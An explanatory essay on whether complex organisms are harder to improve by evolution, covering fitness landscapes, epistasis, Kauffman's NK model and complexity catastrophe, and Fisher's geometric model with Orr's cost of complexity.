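# Evolvability and complexity: do organisms become harder to improve as they grow more complex?

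## What makes an organism easy or hard to improve?

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variants that natural selection can use for adaptation. Biologists disagree about whether complex organisms have less of it than simple ones. One argument that they do is that a complex organism has many interdependent parts, so a change to one can disturb others, and a random change should do harm more often than it helps. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) opens with a passage from the biologist J. T. Bonner, who wondered in 1988 how complex organisms evolve at all when they have so many genes, so many effects of each gene, and such a long development that a mutation could disrupt. Because complex organisms did evolve, any theory of this difficulty must also explain how lineages overcame it.

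Researchers ask the same question about AI systems that help build their successors, because they want to know whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder. The biological results may not apply to AI, since engineers and training algorithms do not change a system by random mutation.

### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the set of traits that develop from that sequence. Mutations change the genotype whether or not the change will help, and they are rare. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) uses a rate for baker's yeast of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter per generation. The yeast genome has 12 million letters, so this rate gives one new point mutation in roughly 160 cell divisions.

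Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a genotype in a given environment. If 100 cells of one genotype leave 150 descendants on average, and 100 cells of another leave 120, their fitnesses over that period are 1.5 and 1.2. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* defines fitness as this ratio of descendants to founders. Selection is the resulting change in the genotypes' shares of the population. In this example, the fitter genotype grows from half of the population to about 56 percent.

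Luck also affects whether a mutation spreads. A mutation begins in a single individual, which may die young even if the mutation is beneficial. In the textbook approximation, a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population, and otherwise it vanishes while it is still rare. Biologists use the term "random drift" for chance changes in how common a mutation is. Drift is stronger in small populations, where it can even spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member.

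### The fitness landscape

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed the fitness landscape, in which every possible genotype has a height equal to its fitness and genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a local optimum, or peak. An adaptive walk is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. It ends at a peak, though not necessarily the highest one.

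Kvitek and Sherlock measured a small fitness landscape in yeast that had grown for 448 generations on scarce glucose. Two kinds of mutation had arisen repeatedly in separate lineages. One disabled the gene *MTH1*. The other added copies of two neighbouring genes, *HXT6* and *HXT7*, whose products carry glucose into the cell. If each kind of mutation counts as one step (although adding the copies took at least three or four events), there are four genotypes: the ancestor, the two single mutants, and the double mutant. They built the double mutant in the laboratory and grew it in competition with the others. Each single mutant beat the ancestor, but the double mutant lost to both single mutants and to the ancestor.

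So an adaptive walk from the ancestor can take either of two first steps, and on this small map it stops there. The evolving population was consistent with this. None of the five clones that Kvitek and Sherlock sequenced had both mutations, and neither did any of the 46 others they tested from later samples. In one part of the population, an *MTH1* mutant spread for a while and then declined as cells with extra transporter genes outcompeted it. This suggests that the second peak was higher, though those cells also carried other mutations. Cells from another branch of the family tree replaced the *MTH1* mutants, which never crossed the valley.

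An adaptive walk treats the whole population as a single point that moves from one genotype to a neighbouring one. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, explain that this suits a population in which helpful mutations are so rare that one genotype takes over before the next helpful mutation appears. The yeast population didn't fit this simplification, because its competing lineages were spread over several points at once.

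The main weakness of Wright's landscape metaphor is that people picture ordinary hills when they reason about it. With *L* genes that each come in two variants, there are 2^*L* genotypes, and each has *L* neighbours that differ from it by one gene. Wright estimated that a true picture for a species would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he drew a contour map in two. A walker on a hilltop can only go down, whereas a genotype with thousands of neighbours can still improve if even one of them is fitter.

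When Kvitek and Sherlock combined the yeast's *MTH1* mutation with a mutation in another gene, *GPB2*, the pair was fitter than either alone. The same was true of the extra transporter genes combined with a mutation in *IRA1*. Each "peak" on the four-genotype map therefore has a fitter neighbor once the map includes more genes.

A fitness landscape with many dimensions can still have many peaks. If every genotype's fitness were drawn at random, the chance that a given genotype with *L* genes beats all *L* of its neighbours would be 1/(*L* + 1), which is one in three for two genes and about one in a thousand for a thousand genes. But the number of genotypes doubles with every added gene, so the expected number of peaks, 2^*L*/(*L* + 1), still grows rapidly, reaching about 50,000 with only 20 genes. Intuition based on ordinary hills gets both facts wrong, and only calculation or measurement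 can show which of them matters for a real organism. In *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, Plutynski finds philosophers of biology split between those who call the landscape picture incoherent and those who value it as a tool for framing and testing hypotheses.

Biologists also use the word "landscape" when the axes are traits such as size or speed, and the genotype affects fitness only through the traits it produces. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* distinguishes the two kinds as genotype-to-fitness and phenotype-to-fitness landscapes. The standard example of a landscape over traits is the smooth surface with one peak that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described in 1930. Both kinds of landscape show fitness in one environment, and a peak can become a slope when the environment changes.

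### Epistasis and pleiotropy

The yeast mutations interact. Biologists call this epistasis: the effect of one mutation depends on which variants are present at other genes. Write *w*₀ for the fitness of the ancestor, *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the single mutants, and *w*₁₂ for the double mutant. Without epistasis, on an additive scale, the gains simply add up:

*w*₁₂ − *w*₀ = (*w*₁ − *w*₀) + (*w*₂ − *w*₀)

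Often the effects of two helpful mutations don't simply add up, but both mutations remain helpful. This is called magnitude epistasis, and it doesn't block improvement. For example, cells with both the *MTH1* and *GPB2* mutations were fitter than either single mutant, but gained less than the two separate gains combined. In sign epistasis, a mutation is helpful or harmful depending on which other mutations are present. Kvitek and Sherlock found that the *RIM15* mutation helps the ancestor but harms a cell that already has the *GPB2* mutation. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* gives a hypothetical example of a microbe that produces more ethanol. It can poison its competitors if it already tolerates ethanol, but otherwise it poisons itself.

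Two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis when each reverses the effect of the other, as *MTH1* and the extra transporter genes do. Parks and colleagues stress that a landscape cannot have more than one peak without it. It does not guarantee a second peak, however, because a third gene may provide a path that avoids the drop in fitness.

Pleiotropy is the effect of one gene or mutation on several traits. In 1995, Halder and colleagues switched on the fruit fly gene *eyeless* in the wrong tissues, and flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with cornea, bristles, pigment and cells that responded to light. The gene affects several traits, although here they all belong to one organ. Pleiotropy makes improvement harder when a mutation that benefits one trait harms another that already worked well.

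### Two meanings of evolvability

Epistasis and pleiotropy together shape how a random mutation affects an organism. Wagner and Altenberg define evolvability in terms of such effects, as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants when acted upon by the genetic system", meaning processes such as mutation and recombination. Some small share of the variants must improve the organism, even if they arise at random.

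Variation and selection don't always produce adaptation, and Wagner and Altenberg's clearest example comes from computing. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by mutating their code and selecting the best, but the mutations scrambled what the programs did and no adaptation followed. Koza succeeded in 1992 by representing programs as trees and exchanging whole branches between them. Both men used variation and selection, but they laid out their programs differently, so random changes had different effects. In an organism, the effects of genetic changes depend on the genotype–phenotype map, which is how development turns differences in genes into differences in traits. Wagner and Altenberg therefore distinguish variation, the differences present in a population now, from variability, its propensity to vary. Variability is a disposition like solubility, which sugar has even when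 it is dry.

Quantitative geneticists, who study the inheritance of measurable traits, use the word "evolvability" for something closer to variation. Their measure is

*I*_A = *V*_A / (trait mean)²

Here *V*_A, the additive genetic variance, is the part of the variation between individuals that comes from gene effects that add up. It governs how a trait responds to selection in the next generation. Dividing it by the squared mean puts traits measured in different units, such as a beak in millimetres and a stem in centimetres, on the same scale. Other biologists use "evolvability" even more loosely. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* cites Kirschner and Gerhart, who use it for the capacity to generate any heritable variation in phenotype, whether or not the variation raises fitness.

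The geneticists' measure is useful because people have taken it in many species. Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, compiled 1,852 estimates from 172 species of plants and animals. The top quarter of species had at least nine times the evolvability of the bottom quarter, and plants had nearly five times that of animals. Neither genome size nor the number of genes predicted the differences. This is only very weak evidence against a penalty on complexity, because the 95 percent interval in their model for a tenfold rise in gene number runs from roughly a ninefold fall in evolvability to an eightfold rise. Even a precise estimate would cover only variants that populations already hold, and a population can have plenty of those but few possible mutations that would produce anything new.

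### What "complexity" counts

Gene number is only one measure of complexity, and perhaps not the best. Humans and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* each have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, but an adult worm has about a thousand body cells, while a human has trillions, of many more types. Gene counts also leave out regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active. Zijmers and colleagues point out that most variants linked to traits in genome-wide surveys lie outside protein-coding regions.

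The number of cell types is a natural alternative measure of complexity, and theorists also count interactions per gene and independent traits. These measures don't always change together. Duplicating a gene adds one to the gene count but may at first leave every trait and cell type unchanged. A mutation in regulatory DNA can bring one gene under another's control, which adds an interaction without adding a gene.

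Traits are the hardest to count because measurements overlap. For example, ten bone lengths that all rise and fall with body size amount to nearly one independent trait. A system's effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which it behaves as if it could vary, and it may be far smaller than the number of traits listed. Interactions are also hard to count. In the NK model, a mathematical landscape that biologists use to study epistasis, the number *K* sets how many other genes affect each gene's contribution to fitness. *K* summarises how strongly fitness effects depend on genetic background, at whatever scale the modeller has chosen, and Parks and colleagues warn against reading it as the number of molecules that a gene's product interacts with.

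Whether a result tests a theory about complexity depends on how complexity is measured. A theory in which organisms become harder to improve as the number of independent traits rises makes no prediction about gene number as such, so the result of Zijmers and colleagues could not refute it even if their interval were narrow.

### A lower peak, a slower climb, or gains that do not last

The statement that complexity makes organisms harder to improve can mean three things, and each has its own body of theory.

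"Harder to improve" can mean that adaptation stops at a lower fitness. Theories of this kind use models of rugged fitness landscapes over genotypes, chiefly the NK model, to study the height of the peaks where adaptive walks stop. The time a walk takes is not part of these theories, and a quick walk could still end on a low peak.

"Harder to improve" can also mean slower to improve. Theorists study this with Fisher's landscape over traits, which has a single peak and no lower ones where an organism could get stuck. Mutations move the organism in random directions, and the more traits it has to keep right, the fewer mutations take it uphill by a useful amount. The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr called the resulting slowdown the cost of complexity. In the basic model, a complex organism has the same maximum fitness as a simple one but takes longer to approach it.

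Finally, an organism may be hard to improve because harmful mutations undo what selection has gained. Theories of error and drift compare how fast copying introduces these mutations with how well selection can remove them. At the yeast rate given above, more than 99 percent of cell divisions produce a copy with no new point mutation. For a genome a hundred times as long, copied with the same accuracy per letter, the figure would be about 54 percent. Many of the new mutations would do no harm, but selection would have more harmful ones to remove, and in a small population more of those would persist through drift.

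A record of fitness over time is not enough to distinguish these cases. In long-running experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, fitness rose quickly at first and then much more slowly. Kvitek and Sherlock suggest that such slowing may reflect a maximum fitness for the particular environment. If so, a simple organism close to its optimum would slow down just as a complex one does. A test of whether complex organisms improve more slowly therefore has to compare organisms of different complexity at a similar distance from their optimum. A test of whether they reach a lower peak has to measure where lineages stop improving, given enough time. A test of how well they keep their gains has to track what happens to an adaptation when mutation increases or the population shrinks.

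## Do interacting genes trap complex organisms on low fitness peaks?

The yeast mutations in *MTH1* and the transporter genes created two peaks with a valley between them. Complex organisms have more genes that could interact in this way, so their adaptive walks might stop at lower peaks. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied this possibility with the NK model, which generates fitness landscapes in which each of *N* genes depends on *K* others. In the model, evolution reaches lower peaks as organisms gain genes, but only if *K* rises along with *N*.

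### How the model works

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give each gene two variants, written 0 and 1, so that a genotype is a string such as 011. The modeller then assigns each gene *K* partners, which can be its neighbours on the chromosome or genes picked at random. Each gene also has a table with one row for every combination of variants at itself and its partners. That makes 2^(*K* + 1) rows, and each row holds a random number between 0 and 1. To find the fitness *W* of a genotype, one looks up the number *w* for each gene and takes the average:

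*W* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_N) / *N*

The random numbers stand in for biological details that nobody knows. Kauffman and Weinberger assume that interactions among genes are so complicated that random draws will reproduce their statistics, even though the draws cannot match the effect of any particular gene. Physicists make a similar assumption when they model spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials.

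Kauffman and Weinberger's smallest example has three genes, each of which depends on the other two (*N* = 3, *K* = 2):

| Genotype | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
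| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The two peaks are 100, with a fitness of 0.83, and 111, with a fitness of 0.70. A population at 011 has three neighbours, and only 111 is fitter, so it takes one step and stops at the lower peak. To get from there to 100, it would have to change both gene 2 and gene 3. Either change alone would lower its fitness, to 0.40 or 0.63, even though both together would raise it, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis. A population at 010 could reach either peak, because it can step to 110, and both peaks are uphill from there.

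The table also shows how interactions hold fitness down. Each gene contributes 0.9 in some genotype, but no genotype gets 0.9 from all three. Gene 3 contributes that much only in 001, where gene 1 contributes 0.1. Physicists call this kind of conflict "frustration."

### No interactions, or all possible interactions

If *K* = 0, there is no epistasis, so each gene has a variant that is better regardless of the other genes. The landscape has a single peak, and every other genotype has an uphill path to it. A random genotype has the worse variant at about half of its genes, so the walk to the peak takes about *N*/2 steps. At the peak, each gene contributes the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which is 2/3 on average. A genome of a thousand genes therefore has a longer climb than a genome of ten, but it reaches the same fitness on average.

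If *K* = *N* − 1, every gene affects every other. Any mutation moves all *N* genes to new rows in their tables, so a genotype's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours' fitness. This is the fully random landscape described earlier, with an expected 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) peaks.

Walks on a fully random landscape are very short. If the population moves to a fitter neighbour picked at random, it climbs on average halfway from its current rank to the top, and the number of fitter neighbours roughly halves. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) uses this halving to show that the average number of steps is at most about log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of genes. More exact calculations put the average near ln *N*, which is 4.6 for 96 genes. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 genes, walks took 5.1 steps on average when every gene affected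 every other, and 48.8 when no genes interacted.

### Why the peaks fall toward the average

Kauffman and Levin argued that on a fully random landscape, a walk ends closer to average fitness as *N* grows. The walk continues as long as the population can expect at least one fitter neighbour. Each genotype has *N* neighbours with random fitnesses, so the walk tends to stop once only about 1 in *N* of all genotypes is fitter.

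The second part of the argument is that averages of many random numbers cluster tightly around the mean. Kauffman and Levin set fitness equal to the share of 1s in a random string of *N* digits, which behaves like the share of heads in *N* coin tosses. In 100 tosses, more than 60 heads come up about 1.8 percent of the time. A genotype with a fitness of 0.60 and 100 neighbours therefore has about two fitter neighbours on average, and its walk will probably continue. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of more than 600 heads is about one in ten billion, so a genotype at 0.60 almost certainly has no fitter neighbour among its thousand. Walks on that landscape stop near 0.55. As *N* grows further, the stopping point approaches 0.5, the average fitness of all genotypes. Kauffman called this fall the complexity catastrophe.

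Kauffman and Levin stated that their result requires fitness to be normalised, for example by taking an average, and genotypes fitter than any given above-average level to become rarer faster than the number of neighbours grows. They noted that the result may not hold on landscapes where neighbours have similar fitness.

The first condition deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if fitness were the sum of the genes' contributions rather than their average, the peaks would rise with *N*, and so would their lead over an average genotype. Peaks also rank higher among all genotypes as *N* grows. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reviews calculations that put the end of a typical walk on a fully random landscape in about the top 0.6 percent of genotypes for 100 genes, and the top 0.06 percent for 1,000.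 The complexity catastrophe is therefore a fall in fitness per gene. It implies that complex organisms are less fit than simple ones only if fitness per gene is the right scale for comparing them, and the model assumes this scale without deriving it from biology.

Kauffman and Levin also tested their argument on simulated networks of genes that switch each other on and off. A randomly chosen rule determined each gene's state from the states of two other genes a moment earlier. Such a network eventually repeats a cycle of states, which they interpreted as a cell type. They scored each network by how closely a state in one of its cycles matched an arbitrary target pattern. In every generation they kept the best of 20 networks and replaced the other 19 with copies of it that had half their connections rewired. After 100 generations, the mean score was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.77 for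 50 genes and 0.67 for 100 genes.

These scores are close to what random sampling would produce. Rewiring half the connections is almost the same as drawing a new network, and 100 generations allowed 1,900 draws. The best of 1,900 random on–off patterns would match a target at about 86, 74 and 67 percent of the genes for the three sizes. The experiment therefore illustrates the statistics of averages, but it is weak evidence that evolution by small steps reaches lower fitness in larger networks. Kauffman and Levin also rewired one to five connections at a time in networks of 50 genes. Fitness levelled off well short of a perfect match, which suggests that evolution by small steps does get stuck. But because these networks were all the same size, the runs cannot show whether larger networks get stuck at lower fitness.

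Kauffman and Levin concluded from the falling peaks that if selection cannot move a complex system far from the average of its kind, some of the order in living cells may be order that typical gene networks have even without selection. They also described a second limit, in which recurring mutations pull a population off a peak it has already reached, but that limit doesn't depend on epistasis.

### How many interactions it takes

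Real genes presumably interact with some genes and not others, so the cases between the two extremes matter most. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, give a simple argument for how high the peaks should be. Suppose the genes fall into separate blocks of *K* + 1, and each gene interacts with every other gene in its block and none outside it. Each block is then a small, fully random landscape, and a peak within it must be fitter than its *K* + 1 neighbours.

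The average contribution of the genes in a block roughly follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*/√(*K* + 1), where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the random numbers in the tables. The largest of *K* + 1 draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln(*K* + 1)) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives

mean peak height ≈ *μ* + *σ* √(2 ln(*K* + 1) / (*K* + 1))

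*NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) gives the same formula as an approximation for NK landscapes with large *K*. For random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, *μ* is 0.5 and *σ* is about 0.29. The formula doesn't include the number of genes, *N*.

Kauffman and Weinberger simulated walks on 100 landscapes for each combination of *N* and *K*. Their results for 96 genes can be set beside the formula:

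| *K* | Peak height from the formula | Simulated height, neighbouring partners | Simulated height, random partners | Steps in walk, random partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | (no partners) | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 34.7 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 16.0 |
| 48 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 9.3 |
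| 95 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.1 |

The formula fails at *K* = 0, where the bell curve is a poor approximation, and slightly overestimates at *K* = 2. It is within about 0.01 of the simulations from *K* = 16 upward.

The highest peaks in the table are at small values of *K*, and they are higher than the peak with no interactions. A gene without partners has only two possible fitness contributions, whereas a gene with two partners has eight, so selection has more to choose from. When *K* is small, this advantage outweighs the conflicts between genes, so a few interactions per gene improve the outcome of evolution in this model.

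Adding genes does not lower the fitness peaks if *K* stays small. With *K* = 2, the simulated peaks were at 0.70 or 0.71 for every genome size from 8 genes to 96. When *K* was half of *N* and the partners were neighbours, the peaks fell from 0.68 with 16 genes to 0.64 with 48 and 0.61 with 96. Durrett and Limic proved that if *K* is fixed and each gene's partners are its neighbours, the fitness per gene of a typical peak approaches a constant as *N* grows.

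Part of their proof explains why a long genome behaves like many short ones. By chance, some genes have one variant that is better whichever variants their neighbours have, so every peak must include it. For *K* = 1, such a gene cuts the chromosome into two segments that selection can improve independently. A longer genome has more of these cut points and so more segments, but the segments don't get longer or harder to improve.

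The difference between the two patterns becomes large at the size of real genomes. For an organism with 20,000 genes, the formula predicts peaks near 0.69 if each gene has ten partners, and 0.51 if every gene affects every other. Whether the complexity catastrophe applies to real organisms therefore depends on whether interactions per gene increase with the number of genes, and that cannot be determined from the model.

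Kauffman and Weinberger tried to estimate *K* for one real case, the part of an antibody that binds to its target. During an immune response, the cells that make antibodies mutate rapidly, and those whose antibodies bind best multiply. Antibodies typically gain six to eight mutations this way. Kauffman and Weinberger treated the mature antibody as a local peak and found that the model gave walks of this length if *K* was about 40. Two years earlier, Kauffman and Levin had explained the same six to eight mutations with a fully random landscape, on which a sequence with 1,000 neighbours should take at most about ten steps. Walk length alone cannot distinguish the two landscapes, so it is weak evidence that *K* is about 40.

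### The best genotype stays good

The complexity catastrophe concerns the peaks that adaptive walks reach. Kauffman and Weinberger reported that the fitness of the highest peak on the landscape, by contrast, appears not to fall as *N* grows, even when every gene affects every other.

This is because each added gene doubles the number of genotypes but gives each genotype only one more neighbour. Very fit genotypes become a smaller share of all genotypes, but the total grows fast enough to make up for it. On a fully random landscape with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard calculation gives the best genotype a fitness near 0.82 when *N* is large. Durrett and Limic prove a similar result for random numbers drawn from a different distribution with a mean of −1, where the best fitness stays near −0.23.

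The value of 0.82 is well above 2/3, the best that a large genome can do without interactions, so interactions make fitter organisms possible. They also make those organisms harder to find. On the landscapes with 96 genes and every possible interaction, walks stopped at 0.58, only about a quarter of the way from average fitness to the best available.

The gap is much smaller when *K* is small. Durrett and Limic cite calculations by Evans and Steinsaltz for a large genome in which each gene has one partner and average fitness is 1. A typical peak has a fitness of about 1.62 and the highest has 1.79, so the typical peak is almost four-fifths of the way from the average to the highest peak.

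Finding the highest peak can be hard for any method, not only for evolution. Altenberg summarises proofs by Weinberger and by Thompson and Wright. If each gene's partners are its neighbours on the chromosome, a computer can find the best genotype in a number of steps proportional to 2^*K* × *N*, which is manageable for small *K*. If the partners are random and *K* is at least 2, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of *N*, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

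That result covers the worst cases, and many landscapes may be easy. It matters little for ordinary adaptation, which doesn't need the best possible genotype. In the simulations, walks with random partners reached slightly higher fitness than walks with neighbouring partners, although the best genotype is much harder to compute when partners are random.

### Objections to the model

Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) argue in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* that the catastrophe results from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not an inevitable feature of evolution. They show through analysis and simulations that relaxing any one of these assumptions weakens it. They conclude that evolution may produce fit genomes even when epistasis is strong. A weaker catastrophe could still hinder adaptation, but we can't infer its size in nature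 from its size in the NK model.

One doubtful assumption in the model is that a mutation gives the changed gene, and every gene it affects, a new random fitness contribution unrelated to the old one. Real mutations often alter a protein only slightly. Another doubtful assumption is that genes interact in a random pattern, although evolution could shape that pattern. When Altenberg built genomes gene by gene and kept only the genes that raised fitness, he got peaks far higher than those of random landscapes with the same interactions.

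Welch and Waxman (2005), in *The nk Model and Population Genetics*, question whether the model's behaviour depends on epistasis. They gave each gene infinitely many possible variants instead of two, so every mutation produces a new variant, for which the model draws new random numbers. They showed that in this limit the NK model is formally identical, at a suitable level of description, to an older model without epistasis, the House-of-Cards model. In that model, each mutation gives a random fitness that doesn't depend on the previous one.

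Welch and Waxman found that this limit often gave results very close to those of the full model with a finite number of variants. Earlier researchers had used the NK model to argue that epistasis shapes how mutations accumulate in evolving molecules. If a model without epistasis produces nearly the same patterns, a good fit between the NK model and molecular data is not evidence for epistasis. The objection is weaker against the argument about peaks, because when each gene has only two variants, two peaks cannot exist without reciprocal sign epistasis.

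A third objection is that an adaptive walk treats a population as a single point. Kauffman and Weinberger acknowledged that real populations of immune cells probably spread out along ridges of the landscape. A large population can also cross a valley. Suppose most of a population is at 111 in the three-gene example. Mutation will keep producing a few individuals at 110, where fitness is lower. If one of their descendants mutates to 100 before the line dies out, the population has reached the higher peak, which an adaptive walk from 111 could not do.

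How much this helps depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the depth of the valley. *Tripping the Walks Fantastic*, Adami's commentary on Kauffman and Levin's paper, cites Weinreich and Chao (2005), who concluded that large populations are likely to escape local peaks rapidly in nature. Dividing a population can also help. Altenberg describes simulations by Bergman and colleagues of whole populations on NK landscapes, with mating and migration along a line. Populations gained more from being subdivided on more rugged landscapes, as Sewall Wright had predicted.

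If populations often cross fitness valleys, they eventually reach higher fitness than the single walkers that stop at peaks in the NK model. Evolution would then slow down at those peaks but not end there, and complexity would affect the speed of adaptation more than its final level.

### Which genes interact

Early work on the NK model suggested that how many partners each gene has matters, but not which genes they are. Simulated peak heights differed by at most 0.03 between neighbouring and random partners. Hwang and colleagues show that the pattern of interactions can nonetheless change the number of peaks enormously.

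If 96 genes with three partners each interact in a block pattern, they form 24 separate groups of four. Each group has 3.2 peaks on average, and any combination of peaks from the different groups is a peak of the whole genome, so the expected total is 3.2²⁴, or more than a trillion. In a star pattern, three hub genes affect all the others, and the other genes have almost no effect on one another. Once the hubs are set, each remaining gene has one best variant, so there can be only one peak for each setting of the hubs. Three hubs have eight settings, so the landscape has at most eight peaks, however many genes the organism gains.

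The formula for peak height also doesn't hold for the star pattern. Nearly every gene ends up with the better of two random numbers, so if there are few hubs, every peak has a fitness close to 2/3. Peaks therefore need not be low even when genes have many partners on average. Among the more common patterns, walks generally end at the lowest fitness when genes interact in separate blocks and at the highest when partners are random.

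Hwang and colleagues also prove that if *K* is fixed and each gene interacts with only a limited set of others, the chance that any path of uphill steps leads from some genotype to its opposite falls exponentially as *N* grows. The opposite genotype has the other variant of every gene. The proof covers block patterns, neighbouring partners and random partners, but not the star.

The obstacle is a pair of genes that show reciprocal sign epistasis whatever the rest of the genome looks like, because no uphill path can change both. Each added stretch of genome may contain such a pair, so a long enough genome almost certainly has at least one. Earlier simulations had suggested that uphill paths become more common in larger genomes, but the simulated genomes were too short to contain these pairs, which are extremely rare when *K* is large.

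So even with few interactions per gene, a long genome will probably be unable to reach its best genotype by uphill steps if it starts from the genotype that differs at every gene. Peak heights can still hold steady as genomes grow. In a genome of 10,000 genes, being stuck with the worse setting of one pair changes only a few of the 10,000 contributions to the average. The number of such pairs and the number of genes sharing the loss both grow in proportion to the genome, so the loss per gene stays about the same.

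## Does each added trait slow adaptation?

In the NK model, populations get stuck on low peaks. Ronald Fisher's geometric model, a landscape over traits, has only one peak, so what matters is how fast a population climbs it. In 1930 Fisher used the model to argue that random changes are less likely to help an organism with many traits. In 2000 Orr calculated that this slows adaptation far more than Fisher's argument suggests. The size of the effect depends on assumptions about mutation that may not hold in real organisms.

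### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each independent trait. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value, and fitness depends only on the organism's distance *z* from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

Fisher worked out the case of three traits. The better phenotypes all lie inside a sphere centred on the optimum, with the organism on its surface. A mutation of length *r* has a ½(1 − *r*/2*z*) chance of landing inside the sphere, where *z* is the organism's distance from the optimum. A tiny mutation therefore helps almost half the time, and one longer than the sphere's diameter, 2*z*, never helps.

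With more traits, the chance follows from a little trigonometry. If *θ* is the angle between the mutation and the direct line to the optimum, the squared distance after the mutation is *z*² − 2*zr* cos *θ* + *r*². The mutation helps if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the direct line, so cos *θ* is usually close to zero. Its typical size is 1/√*n*, and √*n* cos *θ* approximately follows a standard bell curve. This gives

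chance that a mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(*x*), where *x* = *r*√*n* / 2*z*

Here Φ(*x*) is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of the bell curve below *x*. In simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (arzwa, 2021), a set of notes on Orr's paper, the bell curve was already a very good approximation with ten traits.

Suppose each mutation is a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, so that *r*/2*z* is 0.05. The chance that a mutation helps is then about 0.46 with 4 traits, 0.31 with 100 and 0.006 with 2,500. With 2,500 traits, mutations would have to be a fifth as long to have a 0.31 chance of helping. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must evolve through small changes.

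### Kimura's correction and Orr's cost of complexity

In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that helpful mutations are often lost before they can spread, which Fisher had left out. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading. The smallest mutations are the most likely to help, but they are also the most likely to be lost, because they raise fitness the least. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation.

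Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, used Kimura's point to calculate the speed of adaptation. He let fitness fall with distance as exp(−*z*²/2). He also assumed that each mutation either spreads or disappears before the next one arises, and that harmful mutations never spread. The average progress per mutation is then a product of three quantities:

(chance that a mutation helps) × (chance that a helpful mutation spreads) × (average distance gained by a mutation that spreads)

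Fisher's formula gives the chance that a mutation helps. The chance that a helpful mutation spreads depends on how much closer it brings the organism to the optimum. If it gains a distance Δ*z*, it raises fitness by about *z*Δ*z*, so it spreads with a probability of about 2*z*Δ*z*. But when there are many traits, even helpful mutations point mostly sideways, and the typical gain is proportional to *r*/√*n*. The chance of spreading therefore falls by a factor of √*n*. The distance gained by a mutation that does spread falls by another √*n*, for the same reason. Multiplying everything together gives

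average progress per mutation ≈ (2*r*²/*n*) × *M*(*x*) × *z*

The function *M*(*x*) equals one half when *x* is zero and falls as *x* increases. Since *x* rises with the number of traits, *n*, progress falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, a decline known as Orr's cost of complexity.

These formulas give the following values when each mutation is a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum:

| Traits | Chance that a mutation helps | Average gain if it helps | Average gain if it spreads | Speed of adaptation |
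|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.38 *r* | 0.61 *r* | 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.064 *r* | 0.11 *r* | 1/51 |
| 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.0065 *r* | 0.012 *r* | 1/220,000 |

As the number of traits rises from 4 to 100, the chance that a mutation helps falls by only a third, but adaptation becomes 51 times slower. Most of the slowdown occurs because each helpful mutation brings less improvement. With 100 traits, a typical mutation that spreads through the population points about 81 degrees away from the direction of the optimum. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) also reports that the mutations favoured by selection point increasingly sideways as the number of traits rises.

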